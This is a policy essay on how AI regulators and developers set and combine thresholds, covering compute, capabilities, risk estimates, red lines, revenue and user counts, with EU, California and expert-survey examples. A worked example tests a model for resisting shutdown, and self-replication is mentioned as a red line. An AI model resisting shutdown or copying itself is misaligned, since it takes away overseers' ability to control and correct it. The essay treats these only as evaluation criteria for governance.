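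Anthropic has begun a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Taken literally, this covers even a small advance, so it avoids the problem of small steps. But "the frontier" could mean Anthropic's best model or the industry's. If it means the industry's, Anthropic would not have to wait when a rival already had a better model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time.

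Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

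These figures are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei earlier said could greatly reduce the risk. They come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little. The AI Futures Project also assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A rule that covered only much stronger models would probably gain less time.

To check compliance, outsiders would need the company's internal records of what its staff and AI agents used each model for. Amodei's proposal that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees would help. Even then, an evaluator would have to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, and the two often overlap. A company could also get around the wait by using a partly trained version of the model before the wait began, or a smaller model trained on the full model's output,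 unless the rule covered both.

Some critics would rather limit the total compute a company devotes to AI research. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limits on finished models let a company keep discovering better training methods, which it can use as soon as the limits are lifted. A cap on research compute would slow those discoveries too. It would need closer inspection than an ordinary compute threshold, because inspectors would have to track thousands of experiments instead of one large training run.

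### Revenue, research spending, users and setting

All the triggers above require someone to measure models or what a company does with them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulation instead focus on the largest AI developers as organisations, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A covered developer's duties could include protecting its model weights and controlling its internal use of AI, which no test of a single model would fully assess.

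This would save regulators work, because they would decide once a year whether a company was large enough instead of classifying each new model. The trigger would also cover a company that spent $2 billion on research but kept every training run just below the compute threshold.

Revenue is even easier to check, because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors. California's SB 53 uses it alongside compute. But a revenue trigger would miss a start-up that raised billions from investors and trained a leading, possibly dangerous model before it had any customers. A trigger based on research spending would cover that company, though accountants would have to separate a large technology firm's AI research from its other work, and the firm would have a reason to label some AI research as product development. A company could also avoid either trigger by splitting into smaller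 ones, unless the law counted them together.

Neither trigger would cover a small group that downloads a powerful model and spends $100,000 removing its safeguards. Regulators would have to place duties on the original developer before it published the weights.

The number of users measures how many people a model could affect. The EU's AI Act already lists it among the criteria for classifying a model as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. User counts suit harms that grow with ordinary use, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. They are a poor guide to the worst dangers, because a terrorist group needs only one account and a model that speeds up its developer's research may have no outside users. Companies can easily count their own customers, but nobody can count the people who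 run a copy of published weights.

Deployment context means where and how people use a system. The AI Act uses it as a trigger for "high-risk" systems, with duties that depend on uses such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. A modest model can do serious harm in those settings without meeting any other trigger in this section. But somebody has to examine each use, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list them all in advance. A company might also forbid a regulated use in its terms of service while knowing that customers ignore the ban.

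| Trigger | Cost of checking | What it covers | Dangerous models it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, and possible before training | Models from large training runs | Efficient, distilled or reasoning models below the threshold |
| Revenue | Very low | Developers that sell a lot | Models from rich start-ups without products, or from state laboratories |
| Research spending | Low to moderate | Developers with large research programmes, including their unreleased models | Cheap modifications of published models |
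| Number of users | Low for online services, very high for published weights | Widely used models | Models that only a few attackers or the developer's own staff use |
| Deployment context | High | Listed uses, however small the model | Models that people misuse secretly or that developers use internally |

Research spending is probably the best of these alternatives for finding the developers of the most advanced models, because developers have to spend heavily before they have anything to sell. Its advantage may shrink as AI takes over more of the research, since a small company could then make discoveries that once required thousands of well-paid staff.

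## How should the kinds of threshold be combined, and who should set them?

The best-known proposal for combining thresholds, by Koessler and colleagues in 2024, uses each kind according to how easily it can be measured. Regulators would use training compute to choose which models to examine, and companies would use capabilities to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Risk estimates would mainly help to set the capability thresholds at the right level. The proposal doesn't include red lines, but many experts would add them as a reason to stop.

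### Why each kind gets a different job

The closer a measure is to actual harm, the harder it is to take. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans before the model exists, probably to within 30%. Testing capabilities requires at least a partly trained model and people who know how to bring out what it can do. To estimate risk, analysts must also know who might misuse the model, how they would get access and how well their victims are defended, none of which can be learned by testing the model. Even the best risk estimates for cyberattacks could be wrong by a factor of ten.

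Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold. In most industries, a company uses it directly, comparing its risk estimate with the threshold before each big decision. A regulator can also use it indirectly, to work out which precautions everyone should take, as US nuclear regulators do when they consider new requirements for power plants. For AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer the indirect use, with companies basing most decisions on capability thresholds derived from a risk threshold. A direct comparison is still worth making in case a capability threshold is set at the wrong level or out of date.

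In both cases they want the estimate to inform the decision but not determine it. The company would also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards. It could even keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggested was too loose, if the capability had large benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimates.

That gives companies a lot of freedom. Risk thresholds are meant partly to make companies act on their estimates, and a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust a number it dislikes. It would be safer to treat the estimate as uncertain but make the procedure that follows strict. For instance, companies could be required to ask for the regulator's permission whenever an estimate exceeds the threshold, which is one of the options that Koessler and colleagues list. A disputed estimate would then not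 block a release automatically, but the company could not dismiss it by itself.

Another weakness of the division of labour is that dangerous models below the compute threshold go untested, however good the capability tests are. Suppose developers release 20 dangerous models in a year. The compute threshold picks out 16 of them for testing, and capability tests identify 14 of those 16. Six dangerous models get through, and perfect tests would have caught only two of them, because the other four were never tested.

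### One model, four tests

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model with 200 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens. The table applies all four tests to it, using the EU's compute threshold and invented thresholds for the other tests.

| Test | Threshold | Result | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, before training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so over | Notifies the regulator, protects the weights and plans its tests |
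| Red line, during and after training | Any success at resisting shutdown in 3,000 trials | No successes, so not crossed | Carries on |
| Capability, after training | Doubles novices' success rate at a set of laboratory tasks | Raises it from 12% to 30%, so over | Adds safeguards and tells its board and the government |
| Risk, before release | Adds one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 100 or more people | Adds one in 12,500 with safeguards, so just under | Releases the model only to vetted users at first |

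The regulator had months of notice because of the compute figure, but could not tell from it that biology would be the problem. The laboratory trial revealed that problem. The company still needed a risk estimate to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which the trial could not show. Its analysts estimated the added risk at one in 2,500 a year without safeguards. They expected the safeguards to stop 80% of dangerous uses, which would reduce the risk to one in 12,500 a year.

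A strict rule would allow a full release, because the estimate is under the limit. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk could be anywhere from one in 125,000 to one in 1,250, and much of that range is over the limit. The company therefore starts with vetted users, which its analysts think will cut the risk by another factor of 20, to one in 250,000. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the true risk is one in 25,000, well under the limit. The estimate informs the decision by showing that a limited release is much safer, though it is too uncertain to settle whether to release the model.

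### When the tests disagree

The most worrying disagreement between compute and capability thresholds involves a small model with a dangerous skill. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens of biological sequences, and the model is better than any chatbot at designing dangerous viruses. Its training took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. It would also have fallen below the threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models in the rescinded US order. The capability result should take priority, because compute was only a stand-in for capability. But somebody has to test the model first, so regulators need another way to find such models, such as alerts from scientists or a rule based on the type of training data.

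The opposite case is a huge translation model that exceeds the compute threshold but has no dangerous capabilities. Its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the regulator doesn't need to take further action.

Capability and risk thresholds can also give different results when a very capable model is strongly protected. Suppose a company has a model that could direct a whole biological weapons project, but keeps it on an isolated network where only 50 vetted employees use it. The model is far over the capability threshold, while the estimated risk may be well under the limit. Both results can be correct. The company has a good case for continuing to use the model under these conditions, but it should still tell the government about the ability, because the low risk estimate depends on the isolation and would no longer hold if the model were stolen.

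A model can also stay below every capability threshold and still cause a great deal of harm, for instance by making thousands of ordinary fraudsters slightly more successful. Comparing total yearly losses with a limit would reveal this harm, which is a good reason to assess some risks that way instead of relying only on capability thresholds.

Red lines have to override the other tests. If a developer has promised that no model able to copy itself onto other computers may exist, it cannot justify keeping one by estimating that the risk is tiny. Otherwise the red line would differ from a capability threshold only in name. Governments should draw few red lines, because each one commits them to ignoring evidence that a particular model might be safe.

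### The order of the tests in Europe and California

The EU AI Act starts with training compute, but the test in *Article 51* is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls the compute figure "an initial threshold" that officials should adjust over time and supplement with capability benchmarks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the remaining steps for companies that have signed it. A company has to finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Throughout the model's life, the company runs quick tests at trigger points it has chosen and justified. A trigger point can be a given amount of training compute, so compute can also determine when a company tests a model's capabilities.

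Before release, the company carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, tests the model, builds risk models, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It then uses its capability tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The Code accepts a very rough estimate, such as the label "moderate" or a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact. The company must consider its analysis when judging whether a risk is acceptable. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, except that the Code does not require a company to derive its capability tiers from a stated limit on risk.

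CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept under the Code, but must do so in advance, so they cannot freely adjust their tolerance just before a release. A company may still update its framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. The Code therefore does not forbid a company from loosening a tier shortly before a launch, though doing so would leave evidence for the regulator.

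California's sequence of steps is simpler. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer checks its training compute and then its revenue. If both exceed the law's thresholds, the developer applies capability thresholds it has written itself, adds mitigations based on the results, and reviews both the results and the mitigations before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not require the developer to estimate a probability, and neither California nor the EU treats any general capability as unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

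The two systems also differ in how they could deal with the small virus-designing model. The European Commission can add such a model to its strictest class if it counts as general-purpose. Under *Article 52*, the developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that less advanced models, or models from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, but left the problem to later legislation.

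From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can check it. All three favour thresholds based on compute and revenue over those based on capabilities, so the state will probably keep a crude first filter for some time.

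### What experts thought of each kind

The main evidence on expert opinion is the survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which 166 people rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in September and October 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The table gives paraphrases of the statements most relevant to the division of labour.

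| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| There should be training-compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Different thresholds should have different roles and use different measures | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, because it is an imperfect proxy | 1.20 |
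| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A company over a risk threshold should examine the system further before deploying it | 1.49 |
| Risk thresholds should not be part of a strict decision rule, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

The experts clearly supported having several kinds of threshold, but they were lukewarm about compute thresholds. They were more positive about using compute only to select models for closer examination (0.68) than about compute thresholds in general (0.28). The statement proposing compute thresholds in general also produced the widest spread of answers in the survey.

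Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and only secondarily in individual decisions. The experts gave much stronger support to using them in deployment decisions. However, it is easy to agree that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions, and some respondents may not have been familiar with the technical idea of deriving one threshold from another.

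The statement was worded negatively, so agreeing with it meant opposing a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system over the threshold. The score of 0.00 means that the experts as a group neither supported nor opposed such a rule. An average of zero can result from strong disagreement, but this statement was not among the five that divided the experts most. They agreed much more strongly that exceeding a risk threshold should lead to further examination, which had the third-highest agreement of any statement in the survey.

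Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of using compute to select models for scrutiny. Their average score was −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else, the largest gap that Schuett and colleagues report. They also tended to oppose separate thresholds for models with published weights (−0.42 versus 0.52), and were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33).

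Companies' resistance to oversight may partly explain this. But judging by the survey's percentages, only about 25 of the people who gave their sector worked in private firms, and the participants who agreed to be named include people from consultancies and software companies as well as AI developers. Some of the private-sector respondents may have known from experience that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

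### The public consultation

In open-ended responses to the OECD's consultation, 26 of the 45 participants argued that compute thresholds should complement other kinds, while three thought compute was sufficient alone and four strongly opposed using it. The most common criticism, from 25 people, was that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. The most common argument in its favour, from 19 people, was that regulators can use it before a developer builds or releases a model.

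When asked about alternatives, 19 participants mentioned capability thresholds, 14 the deployment context or number of users, and 13 risk thresholds. Only three mentioned self-replication as a red line. One participant said that several AI agents working together may behave in ways that no test of one agent would reveal, a problem that thresholds for single models would miss.

Participants in the consultation, which was not a poll of the public, included Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had written on opposite sides of the debate about compute. At least three participants also took part in the expert survey.

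### How far to trust the survey

The survey is evidence of what one group of specialists thought in 2024, but it cannot show that the division of labour works. Most of the people invited already advised the OECD. Of those who gave a location, 31% lived in the United States, 16% in the United Kingdom and 14% in France, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in China or poorer countries.

The number of people answering also fell from about 160 on the first questions to about 113 on the last ones, so the later results may overrepresent people who were especially interested in thresholds. The published figures for those who finished (116) and those who didn't (55) add up to 171 instead of 166, and the paper does not explain the difference. Schuett and colleagues ran no further statistical analyses because the sample was small.

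The survey's wording probably increased the measured support for thresholds. No statement let respondents say that thresholds are the wrong tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have suggested thresholds are desirable. Some statements also combined a claim with a reason for it. Someone who thought risk estimates were reliable but still opposed strict rules, for example, would have had trouble answering the last statement in the table.

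The survey is not a fully independent check on the proposal. Jonas Schuett is an author of both papers, and the definitions given to respondents drew on the proposal. Markus Anderljung, another author of the proposal, was among the respondents. One person's answers hardly change an average across more than 100 people, but the shared definitions may have led respondents towards the proposal's way of dividing up the subject.

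Finally, the answers date from autumn 2024, before developers showed how much reasoning and reinforcement learning could improve a model without much more training compute, and before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Support for compute thresholds might well be lower today, and trust in thresholds that companies set for themselves is very unlikely to have risen.

### Who should decide

The only option the experts supported was having a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people set thresholds, which scored 1.08. They were neutral (−0.03) about a mixed system in which governments might set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds. Leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42, and leaving it to companies for now and governments eventually scored −1.03. The experts' clearest view was against leaving it to AI companies alone, which scored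 −1.43, the lowest score in the survey.

Companies in California write their own capability thresholds, which looks closer to the options the experts disliked. The EU's Code resembles the mixed system, about which they were neutral. In neither place does a panel of the kind they favoured set binding thresholds.

Companies have had so much influence for good reason. They know what their models can do and how people use them, often months before anyone else. A government that wrote detailed capability thresholds without their help would probably choose tests that were already out of date. Companies can also change a threshold within weeks when a new danger appears, while a legislature may take years.

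But knowing most about a risk does not give a company the right to decide how much of it other people should bear. The company may also have an incentive to take too much risk. Suppose an early release would earn it an extra $50 million but add a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing society $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $100 million, so on this simple comparison the company should wait. But if the company has only $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss is just $5 million, and it gains by going ahead. The experts' agreement that conflicts of interest can affect thresholds (1.54) was the second highest in the survey.

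Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Whoever sets them must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safety is worth paying for, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. These are political choices, and companies already make them implicitly every time they release a model. A government at least has to answer to some of the people who would be harmed.

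However, governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly probability of one in a million as acceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels required one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but not enough to explain that gap. Officials with legitimate authority evidently do not arrive at a single correct limit, and a company operating in both countries would still have to ask which one applied.

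A panel could combine companies' knowledge with other people's interests, but some survey participants warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That seems a bigger obstacle to writing a test of hacking skill than to discussing how high a chance of disaster people should have to accept. A panel also has no authority unless a government gives it some, and companies could dominate it if they supplied most of the information.

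Setting thresholds is easier to divide among the parties if they separate questions of value from technical ones. Governments could set the acceptable level of risk and any red lines, after consulting the public and an advisory panel. Companies could propose capability thresholds and tests that would keep risk below that level, and a regulator could reject proposals that wouldn't. Governments could also set the compute threshold, which matters less because it only determines which companies have to do the tests.

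Someone other than the party that sets the thresholds should check whether a model has crossed them. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds received the highest agreement in the survey (1.56). The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to governments (0.89) or companies (0.79) for these checks. Support for third-party checks fell to 0.46 when the statement also allowed unaccredited auditors.

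### Common minimum levels

Even well-meaning companies have trouble keeping strict thresholds while their rivals have loose ones. Suppose the company in the four-test example requires safeguards when a model doubles novices' success rate in the laboratory, while its rival requires them only when a model triples it. Both companies have models that multiply the rate by two and a half. The stricter company spends three months on safeguards, while its rival releases its model immediately and wins the customers. When the stricter company next revises its framework, its managers will have a strong reason to change "doubles" to "triples".

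*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes to reduce this pressure with common minimum levels and a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. Google DeepMind accepts part of the argument. Its framework, which the paper quotes, says that the company's measures will effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

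Company policies already have some features in common. METR, in a count the paper cites, found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The wording overlaps most for the lower level of biological risk. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly similar harm, but no other company in the comparison has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, so there is nothing to harmonise it with.

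The main weakness of this approach is that a minimum every company already accepts will usually be the loosest of their thresholds. For automated AI research, the researchers chose a threshold based on OpenAI's because a model would reach it later than Anthropic's, so both companies could accept it. In the laboratory example, the minimum would be "triples", and the stricter company would still lose its three months.

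A loose minimum could still prevent companies from retreating further. Anthropic could not have dropped its cyber category in February 2026 if an enforceable minimum had required one. But governments that want to end the race, rather than just limit how far it goes, will have to set a minimum stricter than what the most lenient company already does.

Copying companies' wording can also produce an industry minimum that is weaker than existing law. The paper bases its biological threshold on mass-casualty attacks because the companies' own thresholds describe attacks on that scale. California's definition of a catastrophe covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that helped with an attack of that size could fall under the law's definition without reaching the industry minimum.

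Numbers would make a minimum easier to compare and enforce, but the evidence does not support them for every risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards standard risk tiers. It recommends tiers that link dangerous capabilities to numerical estimates of expected harm, and systematic qualitative modelling where such estimates are impossible. For now, this would probably mean rough numerical tiers for cyberattacks and tiers carefully defined in words for biological weapons.

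A shared measurement would be useful even before anyone agrees on where to set the threshold. If both companies in the example had to run the same laboratory trial and publish the result, customers and regulators could see that the two models gave novices the same help and that only one had extra safeguards. As long as each company uses its own test and baseline, outsiders cannot tell which has the looser threshold.
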